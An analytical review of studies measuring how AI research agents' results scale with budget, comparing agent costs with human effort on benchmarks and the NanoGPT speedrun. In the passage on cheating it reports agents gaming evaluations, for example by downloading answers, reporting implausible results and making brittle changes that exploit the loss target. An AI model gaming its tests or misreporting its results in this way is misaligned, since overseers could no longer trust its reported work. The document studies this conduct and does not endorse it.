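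Ordinary tuning software did better than the agents. Fifteen combinations of model and agent software had two hours each, and the best, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 8.08×. SMAC, a standard program for tuning settings automatically, reached 11.53× in the same time without using a language model, and even random search reached 10.20×. People had given these programs a list of settings to vary, while the agents had to make their own, but the listed settings all came from public documentation. At equal cost rather than equal time, the comparison would be worse for the agents, because running them also means paying for tokens.

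The factor study shows how much the shape of the curve depends on the model. Deng and colleagues ran nine models five times each in the same agent software, with ten rounds per run. Their score combines investment performance with fidelity to the original idea. Costs cover only API use and are given in yuan per task.

| Model | Score after 3 rounds | After 6 | After 10 | Cost of 10 rounds | Cost per point gained after round 3 |
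|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 92.5 | 116.9 | 3.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.2 | 83.1 | 92.7 | 39.6 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.4 | 73.5 | 83.4 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 13.0 | 0.36 |

Every model gained between 13 and 26 points after the third round, but they stopped improving at different times. In the last four rounds, GLM-5.2 gained 1.6 points, its successor GLM-5.3 gained 9.5, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained nothing. The data only partly support the conclusion that better models get more out of longer runs. Across the eight models with an outside capability rating, the ranking by that rating exactly matched the ranking on investment performance after three rounds, but the rating's rank correlation with the later gain was 0.48, which could easily be chance with so few models.

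Deng and colleagues also swapped models in the middle of a run. When GLM-5.3 did the first three rounds and the weaker Qwen3.7-Plus did the other seven, the final score was 76.4. When Qwen did the first three and GLM-5.3 did the other seven, it was 72.3. Deng and colleagues stress the value of a good start, and the score was higher when the stronger model did the first three rounds than when it did the last seven. Still, Qwen added only about 9 points to what GLM-5.3 alone scores after three rounds, while GLM-5.3 added 38 to what Qwen alone scores after three. Both mixed runs scored well below the 92.7 that GLM-5.3 reached by doing all ten rounds.

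### The $3,000 research projects

All of these tasks come with a score that an agent can try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They used the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about controlling the personas of language models and one about detecting when the kind of data given to a table-reading model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit and a separate GPU allowance to produce a paper worth publishing at a top conference. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results.

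The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found a few of the minor results interesting. But the agents had not made substantial progress on the questions.

Neither agent was limited by its budget. One spent $1,130 on the API and $392 on GPUs, and the other spent $1,235 and $69. Both could see how much money was left, and their instructions encouraged them to use it. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused. Its work had nearly all the same faults.

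Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Buntz adds that members of the core team are publicly associated with the view that rapidly self-improving AI is not imminent. But I don't think bias explains the rejections, because the agents' own reviewing tool, which was given only the finished PDF, never recommended acceptance in 14 rounds. A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested only one budget. It shows that these agents couldn't produce a good paper with $3,000, but we can't extrapolate from that to $30,000 or a newer model.

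### What went wrong in the later hours

The most common problem was that agents settled on one approach too early. In *INFERENCEBENCH*, 94% of runs ended with the same serving software, vLLM, and the median run tried just one set of non-default settings in two hours. The agents knew the relevant techniques, which appear in nearly every transcript, but rarely tested them. In *ResearchGym*, more than 20 runs on one problem produced methods with different names but the same basic recipe. One of the $3,000 agents planned to explore for 42 hours but stopped after five, dropping the alternatives when its first method gave some positive results.

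Garikaparthi and colleagues found that after about nine hours their agents were mostly retrying, debugging and repeating similar experiments, which they link to the agents losing track of a growing history. One agent checked on a training job more than 55 times without noticing that it had stalled. In *INFERENCEBENCH*, agents kept the same settings in 81% of server restarts, which suggests that they were recovering from crashes rather than testing anything.

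Agents also lost good results that they already had. *INFERENCEBENCH* rescored each run by the best valid server it had measured, instead of the one it ended with. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 3.89× to 7.77×. The average for the best agent on each workload rose from 8.62× to 12.34×, which closes about 70% of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, to the best tuning software's 14.30×. Lucky measurements inflate that figure a little, but a large part of this plateau came from failing to save the best version.

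The last cause is faulty scoring. A loop keeps whatever scores well, so a single wrong measurement can permanently stop its progress. In one Kaggle contest, an agent's code compared text labels with numbers, and the scoring function returned a perfect error of zero for any prediction, so no correctly scored program could replace that one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that when agents measured their own results, the average percentile was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With a fixed test that the agents could not see, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Earlier work had attributed such stagnation to overfitting, meaning that the programs had adapted to quirks of the test data. The results with the fixed test show that the main cause was noisy and inconsistent measurement.

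Some agents cheated. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks in another benchmark, but an audit of its code cleared only six of those results. On a set of financial questions, the agent had downloaded the answers and looked them up. One server in *INFERENCEBENCH* reported an implausible 118 million tokens per second. Longer runs give agents more opportunity to cheat, and *INFERENCEBENCH* attributes part of the flat curve after two hours to a higher rate of invalid runs, including runs flagged for cheating. Even in the factor study, where scores kept rising, seven of the nine models drifted further from the assigned idea between rounds six and ten. In the $3,000 projects, however, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

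### Would better scaffolding remove the plateaus?

One objection is that these results reflect poor scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory, rather than the limits of the models themselves. If plateaus come from unsaved files and unreliable tests, ordinary engineering should fix them, and the returns to long runs would then be much better than these experiments suggest.

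This is clearly right for some of the plateaus. AIRA2's hidden test turned a flat curve into a rising one with the same model. *INFERENCEBENCH* made an even simpler change, telling agents to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, log every result, and keep the last 15 minutes for checking the final server. Claude Opus 4.7's result rose from 2.25× to 8.61×, and its valid runs rose from 5 to 11 out of 12. No plausible increase in its time budget would have improved its results as much.

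However, the same instructions raised GPT-5.4 only from 5.08× to 5.51×, and both models stayed below the tuning software. The prompt made agents more careful without making them search much more widely. Scaffolding also had a limited effect in AIRA2, where letting workers run code and debug over many steps, instead of answering a fixed prompt once, added 5.5 points after three hours but only 2.3 after 72. This suggests that it saved time but did little to raise the level the search eventually reached.

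Direct attempts to improve how agents choose experiments have gone worse. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave agents a tool for running experiments in parallel, and results fell, partly because one agent mistook empty logs for a failure and canceled three jobs. When they told agents the core idea of the missing method, the agents understood it but mostly still failed to beat the older methods, so at least for GPT-5, carrying out an idea was as much of an obstacle as having one. Kirgis and colleagues required agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. In the personas project, the second agent approved the first request. According to Buntz, the team also gave the stronger Claude Fable 5 logs from pilot runs and asked it to repair the scaffold, but it made the same kinds of mistakes, such as relying heavily on a single sample.

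Results vary widely between models even when the scaffold is held fixed. In the factor study, nine models in the same software finished anywhere from 33 to 93. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* allows comparisons between scaffolds as well as between models, on a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. After 24 hours, Kimi K3 had closed 24% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in one scaffold and 22% in another. Among models that set any record in the Claude Code scaffold, the range was 12% to 41%. The highest was Fable 5, which kept improving for more than a week and reached 82%.

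A plateau in an agent's score curve is weak evidence about the task until someone has checked the tests, saved files and instructions for faults. Those faults are easy to fix, and a lab that spends thousands of dollars on long runs has good reason to fix them first. Narrow exploration has been harder to fix, and so far a newer model has helped more than a new scaffold.

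## The NanoGPT speedrun: agent dollars against human dollars

To judge whether a laboratory should have spent the money on people instead of an agent, we need to compare the agent's score curve with one for human effort. Few research tasks have a long enough public history to draw the human curve, but the NanoGPT speedrun does. It is an open contest, running since 2024, to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible.

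Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), the code repository that hosts the contest, fixes the hardware, the data and the target. Entrants train a model on eight H100s until its loss on a held-out sample of FineWeb, a collection of web text, is at most 3.28. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model took 45 minutes to reach that loss. Entrants can change almost anything else, including the model's architecture, its low-level code and its optimizer (the rule that updates the weights during training). Results vary from run to run, so an entry must include enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that its average loss meets the target.

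By April 2026, 82 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to about 82 seconds, a 33-fold speedup. Some of the methods spread beyond the contest. Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third record, was used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR classified the first 77 records in April 2026. The first 20 mostly applied or adapted techniques from elsewhere, while a third of the later ones were inventions, which cost far more than borrowed techniques.

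### The human price of a 1% gain

In July 2026, METR estimated the cost of human progress on the speedrun. It interviewed two contributors, who together held 25 of the records, and asked how many hours six of those records had taken, including time spent on failed ideas.

| Record | Speedup | Hours reported | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
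| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14.5 |

At $150 an hour, these records cost about $2,170 per 1%. Individual prices range from about $580 for record 43, a one-line change based on an existing paper, to $8,000 for record 38, which took days of tuning that brought no benefit at first.

For the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussion and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but its total for the six records from the interviews was too low by a factor of 1.58. Applying that correction everywhere gives about 16 hours, or $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The two methods agree partly because the interviews set the correction. The factor is based on only six records, so its 95% interval is wide, at 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to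 roughly $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%.

On the corrected figures, all the human work up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours and cost $250,000. About the first $50,000 paid for the records before number 19, when each 1% cut in training time cost only about $200 because contributors were mostly importing known techniques. The remaining $200,000 paid for a 57% cut in training time, equivalent to 84 successive cuts of 1% at about $2,400 each.

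The cost of each further gain stayed surprisingly flat as the record time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Normally it rises as the easy ideas run out. Both contributors said that good ideas were getting harder to find, but that better tools and sharper intuitions had made up for it. Progress was less regular per month than per hour of work. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then dropped suddenly.

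The $2,500 excludes the work of researchers whose papers inspired some records and the time of people who tried and never set one. It also excludes general thinking about the speedrun, which could matter a great deal. One contributor estimated this at about 500 hours over the year, for 18 records. That is 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours spent directly on each of the six records. GPU time is also excluded, but it was cheap. Each contributor spent about $3,000–4,000 on it across all their records, or roughly $240–320 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of labor. Most of these omissions make human progress look cheaper than it was, and so make the agents look worse.

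### What $10,000 of agent work bought

METR then gave six models the same task, starting from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on API calls and GPU time over five days. It had continuous access to 32 H100s and could run experiments in parallel. The scaffold prompted agents to explore with a few training runs and confirm promising changes with eight, and prompted them to continue when they declared the job finished.

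Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, whereas GPU time was less than a tenth of the human cost. One contributor said of the human work, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents spent heavily on compute to test small variations. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by rearranging the same few settings.

With this many noisy measurements, an agent's best time is partly luck. METR therefore re-ran, at least 40 times each, every solution that an agent claimed as progress and the three best intermediate solutions from each $500 of spending. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, with roughly log-linear returns into the thousands of dollars. GPT-5.5 ended about 1% faster than the starting program, and Opus 4.8 ended about 1.5% faster, a saving of 1.3 seconds.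 One or two human records typically gain as much.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and judged whether they were good enough to merge into the shared code. The largest were these:

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the training schedule and give more of it to the last stage | 0.6–0.8% | Merge, good |
| Opus 4.8 | Let the model attend to less text in some layers during the last stage | 0.6% | Merge, less general |
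| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule until the loss touches the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Use a running average of the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Merge, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating part of the network when the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Rewrite the code that loads the training data | 0.4% | Merge, good |

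The estimates come from the agents' intermediate scores and, with the smaller changes included, add up to more than the re-validated totals. The maintainer would merge about 70% of the ideas, but these account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves gains of roughly 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's data loader the "coolest one" and described most of the other ideas as "fiddling with knobs", acceptable but unlikely to help with other models.

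The two rejected changes in the table exploit the 3.28 loss target. A program that stops as soon as its loss touches 3.28 records a faster time without improving the training method. Human records have already passed the maintainer's review, so it is fairer to compare them with only the agent gains that are mergeable, although METR's main results count everything that survived re-validation.

### Where the two curves meet

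The expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which an agent and people produce the same gain for the same money. If people charge P dollars for each 1%, it is the x at which the agent's gain, A(x), equals x/P per cent. At $2,500 per 1%, METR puts Opus 4.8's horizon at $3,300, so the agent's first $3,300 must have bought a speedup of 3,300/2,500 = 1.32%. GPT-5.5's horizon is $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 have horizons of zero, and the lowest of the other four is $600.

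Because the human price is uncertain, METR repeated the calculation with a much lower price and a much higher one. Dividing each horizon by the price gives the agent's speedup at that point.

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup there | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

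The $14,400 figure is an extrapolation, because the agent runs stopped at $10,000. It assumes that Opus 4.8 stays at its final speedup of about 1.44% until the human line reaches that level. If the agent had kept improving after $10,000, the true horizon at that price would be higher.

Plotted as scores against spending, the speedups show log-linear returns only for the first few thousand dollars. Between $120 and $3,300, Opus 4.8 gained an average of 0.25 percentage points per doubling of spending. Over the rest of its budget, it gained only about 0.12 points in total. GPT-5.5's score flattened even more sharply, rising 0.02 points as its spending quadrupled from $2,300 to $9,400.

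Because of this shape, the horizon is much more sensitive to some changes in the human price than to others. Once the agent's curve is flat, the horizon rises roughly in proportion to the price, so quadrupling the price from $2,500 raises Opus 4.8's horizon 4.4-fold. On the rising part of the curve, a small change in price can move the crossing a long way. Cutting the price from $2,500 to $1,000 shrinks the horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead.

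METR argues that the speedup at the crossing should be fairly stable even if the dollar figure isn't. This is true for prices above $2,500, where the speedup changes by a tenth, but not for lower prices, where it falls from 1.32% to 0.12%. A price below $2,500 is quite possible, since the AI judge's uncorrected estimate was $1,500. If background thinking doubled the price to $5,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be around $7,000.

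Counting only mergeable changes has the same effect as lowering the human price. If 60% of the agent's gain is mergeable at every point on its curve, the agent and human curves cross where 0.6 × A(x) = x/2,500, or A(x) = x/1,500. Opus 4.8's speedup was at most 1.32% before spending reached $3,300, so its horizon on this basis is at most about $2,000.

### Why the horizon overstates what an agent is worth

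Spending $3,300 on Opus 4.8 saves nothing, because people would have charged the same for that speedup. The saving is largest at a lower spend, where the agent's curve has the same slope as the human line, and the buyer should switch to people at that point. This assumes that people can improve the agent's version as cheaply as the original, which is true in the apple-picking model, where agents can find only some kinds of improvement.

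The sensitivity figures imply that Opus 4.8 could save a buyer at most about $2,000, if its curve stays below the $1,000-per-1% line after crossing it at $120. Beyond that crossing, x dollars buys a speedup of less than x/1,000 percent, which is worth less than 2.5x dollars of human labor at $2,500 per 1%. The agent's speedup before $3,300 is also worth at most $3,300. The two limits are equal at x = $1,320, where the saving would be $3,300 − $1,320 = $1,980. A buyer would have to stop the agent at the right time to save that much. Letting it run to $10,000 would buy a 1.44% speedup, which people would have supplied for $3,600.

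The two measures also respond differently to a cheaper scaffold. METR considers its own scaffold inefficient, because agents with constant access to 32 GPUs ran many wasteful experiments, but it expects that cutting the waste would hardly move the horizon. Its figures support this. If the agent achieved the same results at a quarter of the cost, the crossing would be where A(4x) = x/2,500. Setting y = 4x gives A(y) = y/10,000, which is the $10,000 row of the table, so y = $14,400 and x = $3,600, only $300 above the current horizon.

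The cost saving would increase more. At a quarter of the cost, Opus 4.8 would reach 1.32% for $825 and save at least $2,475, compared with at most $1,980 before. METR finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate, and it works well for ranking agents whose progress stops. The saving is more useful for deciding how to divide a research budget.

### Contamination and earlier work by agents

METR's choice to start agents from record 78 was a compromise. It had first started them from record 12, set in November 2024, and found that they already knew about later improvements. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had introduced in record 14. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but several of its changes closely resembled those in later records. METR did not use those runs as evidence.

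The training data of every tested model except Opus 4.8 ended before record 78 was set, and none of the models, including Opus 4.8, showed any knowledge of later records when asked. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun itself. If they do, the measured returns are better than the same models would achieve on an unfamiliar problem.

Starting from record 78 also lowers a new agent's horizon, because it cannot claim gains that earlier AI systems already made. METR's April classification lists four records credited to AI systems together with human co-contributors: Hiverge (record 32), Locus (60), Aster (69) and Station (72). METR rated none of them as deep, though Station noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug people had missed for months. It is hard to estimate what the four records cost, because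 nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded them or how closely people directed the work.

The study also compares only people working alone with agents working alone. A researcher could instead have an idea, let an agent tune it overnight and discard the brittle results in the morning. If people choose well when to use agents, the curve for this hybrid approach should lie above both of the others. But they may not choose well, and METR points to an earlier experiment in which people did worse with AI help than without it. Measuring the hybrid curve would take a controlled trial comparing similar researchers working with and without agents.

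The closest thing to a hybrid run comes from the speedrun's optimizer track, where entrants can change only the optimizer and related settings, and are scored on the number of training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours on H200s, which are faster than H100s. Opus 4.7 cut the count to 2,930 steps, below the human record of 2,990. The GPU time would have cost $28,000–42,000 even at the $2–3 an hour that *AlphaLab* assumes for an H100.

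The agents depended heavily on people. They could read the proposals that human entrants were posting, and their best programs combined several of them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or fixating on one method. Opus 4.7 repeatedly stopped to ask for direction, once leaving the project idle for two and a half hours. The result shows that agents can add something to human ideas, but it doesn't show what that addition would cost if the human ideas also had to be paid for.

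### Newer models on the optimizer track

In August 2026 Prime Intellect ran a more controlled test on the same track, with 18 models and no internet access. Each run had eight H200s. Agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss, while the best human entry needed 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times with fixed random seeds and beat the target loss by a safety margin. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising after about a day.

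The results below come from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The GPU-hours are calculated from the length of each run. The last column is the number of steps saved after the first day divided by the number of times the running time doubled.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | GPU-hours | Steps saved per doubling after day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 1,670 | 91 |
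| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 557 | 81 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent scaffold) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 691 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 576 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 1,171 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 211 | – |

Fable 5's early lead over Opus 4.8 is clearer than any difference in their later rates of progress. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day, compared with 110 for Opus 4.8, but afterwards both saved about 90–100 more steps per doubling. Two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps after 24 hours, so small gaps in the table mean little. Fable 5 ran for three doublings and Opus 4.8 for one and a half, and nobody knows whether Opus 4.8 would have kept up its rate.

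Opus 4.8's results in the two experiments show how much the starting point matters. Here it cut the number of steps by 8.3% from an optimizer baseline that left out many known improvements. It cut training time by only about 1.5% from record 78, which already included 77 rounds of improvements.

Fable 5's expenditure horizon can't be calculated for this track because there is no estimate of the human cost, but its GPU bill allows a rough comparison. At $2–3 an hour, 1,670 GPU-hours cost $3,300–5,000. Going from 3,290 steps to 2,726 equals about 19 successive cuts of 1%, so each 1% cut cost roughly $180–270. That excludes tokens, the discarded runs and the higher price of an H200.

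Fable 5 was about as expensive as people when both were mostly applying known techniques. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the winning ingredients all resembled existing ones in the literature. The speedrun's first 18 records also came mostly from known techniques, and they cost people about $200 per 1%. That is a better comparison than the human price of $2,500, which would make Fable 5 seem to cost a tenth as much. The test does not show how much a further gain from Fable 5 would cost once the known techniques ran out.

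The stronger models got more from each experiment because they handled noise better. Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated the noise, and in most of the best runs the agents measured it themselves. They tested borderline ideas on three seeds, ran eight only when the odds justified it, and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 even paired changes that were each harmful alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Weaker models dropped whole families of methods after a single run, or blamed an idea for a crash caused by their own bug. Much of the waste that METR attributes to its scaffold could therefore disappear with a better model.

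### The record since April

Agents have also made progress on the main, timed track. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its automated research system lowered the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 in June. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have charged about $6,900 for that 2.8% gain, so the system was cheaper only if its whole search, including experiments and failed branches, cost less.

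By late October the record stood at 39.9 seconds. Getting there from record 78 was equivalent to about 76 successive cuts of 1%, which would have cost people $190,000 at the old price. That is nearly as much as the estimated cost of all the work between record 19 and April 2026, but the improvement took about half the time. Either far more effort went into the contest over the summer or a 1% gain became much cheaper. Agents may be part of the reason, but we can't tell from the record times alone how much they contributed and how much came from new human ideas.

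Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in a single record by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This sixfold speedup exceeds all the progress from the start of 2025 until then. At $2,500 per 1%, it would be worth about $444,000, more than the estimated cost of all human work on the speedrun up to April.

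METR chose the speedrun partly because its progress was regular, with no record after number 19 contributing more than 8%. The $2,500 price describes that period well enough to compare agents that tune an existing program. But it leaves out the chance that the next few weeks of work will produce an idea like Brunborg's, so using it to choose between agents and people assigns that chance no value.

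## TasteVal: more thinking for each experiment

METR's agents spent most of their speedrun money on experiments, many of them small variations on the same few settings. A researcher with the same chips might have run fewer experiments and thought harder about each one. An agent that thinks longer might predict a result instead of running the experiment, or notice early that a training run is unlikely to succeed. If that works, a laboratory that can't get more chips for its experiments can still speed up its research by buying more tokens.

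*TasteVal*, released in October 2026, contains the most direct test of this so far. It is a benchmark of research taste, or skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark supplies the problems, so it doesn't test skill at choosing them.

### A researcher who can't write code

The benchmark consists of eight research problems that its developers keep private to prevent contamination. They have published one example of the format, in which an agent must select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed script trains a very small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on held-out text in each language.

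The model under test plays the Researcher. It can read files, search the web and describe experiments, but it can't write or run the code for them. A second agent, the Coder, implements each description and returns a report without suggestions or conclusions. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 with the same settings, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer.

The Researcher runs one experiment at a time until it has used 40 hours on an H100 or 120 hours have passed. The 40 hours count only time when the GPU is active, so thinking between experiments uses no experiment compute. The 120-hour limit also leaves plenty of time for thinking, since the median model run took 48 hours.

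The developers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who directed the same Coder under the same limits. On the benchmark's scale, a naive solution scores 0 and the best human attempt scores 1.

### A compute multiplier from two score curves

*TasteVal* calculates the compute multiplier at the highest score that both the experts and the model reached. The invented example below gives the GPU-hours at which the best expert and two models first reached each score.

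| Score | Best expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 40 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 36 | never | 15 |
| 1.1 | never | never | 38 |

Model A's final score was 0.8. The expert took 16 hours to reach that score and the model took 40, so its multiplier is 16/40 = 0.4. Model B beat the expert's best score of 1.0, so the comparison uses 1.0. The expert took 36 hours to reach that score and the model took 15, so its multiplier is 36/15 = 2.4. Model B's multiplier is six times Model A's, although its final score is only 1.4 times as high.

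The calculation doesn't count anything B did after the first 15 hours. The developers therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 instead of the experts, and convert the result using models that can be measured against both. The conversion rate varies up to ninefold between problems, so a multiplier above 1 is a less direct measurement than it appears.

### What the extra thinking bought

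To measure the returns to thinking, the developers ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort and in a variant called ReAct-Super-Think. A Researcher can normally sleep while an experiment runs, but in this variant it has to keep working until it has produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment has finished. Most of the extra thinking therefore happens while the GPU is already busy.

| Opus 5.0 setting | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score | Experiments canceled per run |
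|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 | 0.92 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 | 1.07 | 0.4 |
| Max | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 | 1.3 |
| Max, Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 | 1.29 | 3.4 |

The multiplier rises at every step, but the last row isn't directly comparable with the others because the developers ran that analysis on only six problems, while the other rows probably cover all eight. In the like-for-like comparison, Super-Think was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary max effort, not the 1.64 times you get by dividing the two multipliers (2.11/1.29).

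That gain required 53% more total spending, so the implied elasticity is ln 1.38 / ln 1.53 ≈ 0.76. Each extra 1% of spending made the experiment compute about 0.76% more productive. But the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.86× to 2.18×, which corresponds to elasticities between −0.35 and 1.8. Six problems are too few to tell whether the extra thinking achieved nothing or doubled the value of every GPU-hour.

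The total cost covers the Researcher's tokens, the Coder, the monitoring software and the GPU. An average run with the newer Opus 5.5 cost $282. Super-Think cost 42% more, or about $400, which implies about $260 for Opus 5.0 at ordinary max effort. Roughly $100 of each figure is GPU time at $2.50 an hour, so API spending alone rose by about 86% from ordinary max effort to Super-Think. The elasticity with respect to API spending is closer to 0.5.

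If the 1.38 is accurate, a Super-Think run reaches a given score in 72% of the GPU time but costs 1.53/1.38 = 1.11 times as much. If API spending is proportional to GPU-hours, Super-Think becomes cheaper once an H100 costs more than about $5 an hour, which is above *AlphaLab*'s $2–3 but below *AIProver*'s $6.88. For a laboratory whose chips are all in use, the relevant figure is instead the value of the experiments it would give up, which could be much higher than any rental price.

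These dollar figures also depend on the software. In preliminary tests, the developers made a small change that let the Researcher reuse more of the text it had already processed. Its API costs fell about fivefold, with no difference in measured performance. Giving both roles to a single agent also saved money. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code, API spending was $101 per run instead of $190, and the multiplier was almost the same (0.80, compared with 0.84).

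Super-Think did change how the model worked. The model commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, set conditions for stopping an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. It also canceled more than twice as many experiments. But thinking can replace an experiment only if it predicts the result well. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 past experiments. On the developers' trend line, these predictions have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the best accuracy that random variation in training allows, so most experiments are still worth running.

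The newer model, Opus 5.5, was better value than Super-Think. It cost about 30% less, and the developers could not statistically distinguish its multiplier of 2.30 from Super-Think's. On the recent trend, a 1.38-fold gain equals about 1.4 months of model progress.

### Other tests of thinking harder

Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, found a much larger effect in a laboratory problem. An agent had to measure a material's thermal properties by heating a simulated sample, with at most four experiments of its own design. It then had to give a range for each property that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In the hardest cases, the software supplied for fitting the data left out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. These are the results for Opus 5.5 in those cases:

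| Effort | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Ranges containing the truth | Improvement in score over medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 3,500 | $0.14 | 62% | – |
| High | 5,100 | $0.28 | 76% | 2.9× |
| Extra-high | 47,200 | $1.54 | 97% | 28× |
| Max | 75,700 | $2.96 | 93% | 23× |

The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the 28-fold improvement mostly reflects fewer ranges that miss the truth, not 28 times as much science. The curve is far from log-linear, with most of the gain between high and extra-high effort and none after that. The small decline at max effort is mostly due to some runs hitting the input-token limit before submitting an answer.

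The extra thinking mainly helped Opus 5.5 interpret its data. With more of it, Opus recognized that the software was missing some physics and based its answer on the one dataset it judged most reliable. Heating the sample gently was often the best way to deal with the flawed software, because the missing physics then mattered less. Opus did this in only 18% of cases even at max effort, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra at its default setting. Older and open-weight models showed no detectable gain from higher settings. Qwen3.8-27B already wrote about 70,000 tokens per task, nearly as many as Opus at max, but its ranges contained the true value only 38% of the time.

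The evidence is weaker for AI research itself. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithms in ten research repositories. A score of 0.1 means matching the original algorithm, and 1.0 is the theoretical optimum. Averaged over three GPT-5.6 models, the score rose from 0.094 at the lowest effort to 0.204 at the highest, while the median cost per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60. At the lowest effort, the average score was slightly below the 0.1 that an agent would have received for leaving the code unchanged.

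More than half of that gain came from one task, where two of the three models scored almost perfectly at the highest effort. Each model also tried each task only once per setting. Higher effort increased testing as well as thinking, with the median number of tests an agent ran in its four hours rising from 4 to 16. Low-effort agents probably left much of their GPU time unused.

In the same study, Claude Opus 5 did not improve steadily with more effort, scoring 0.272 at low effort, 0.288 at medium and 0.225 at max. But it spent almost as much on the ten tasks at low effort ($181) as at max ($195), so its results provide very little evidence about the returns to spending more.

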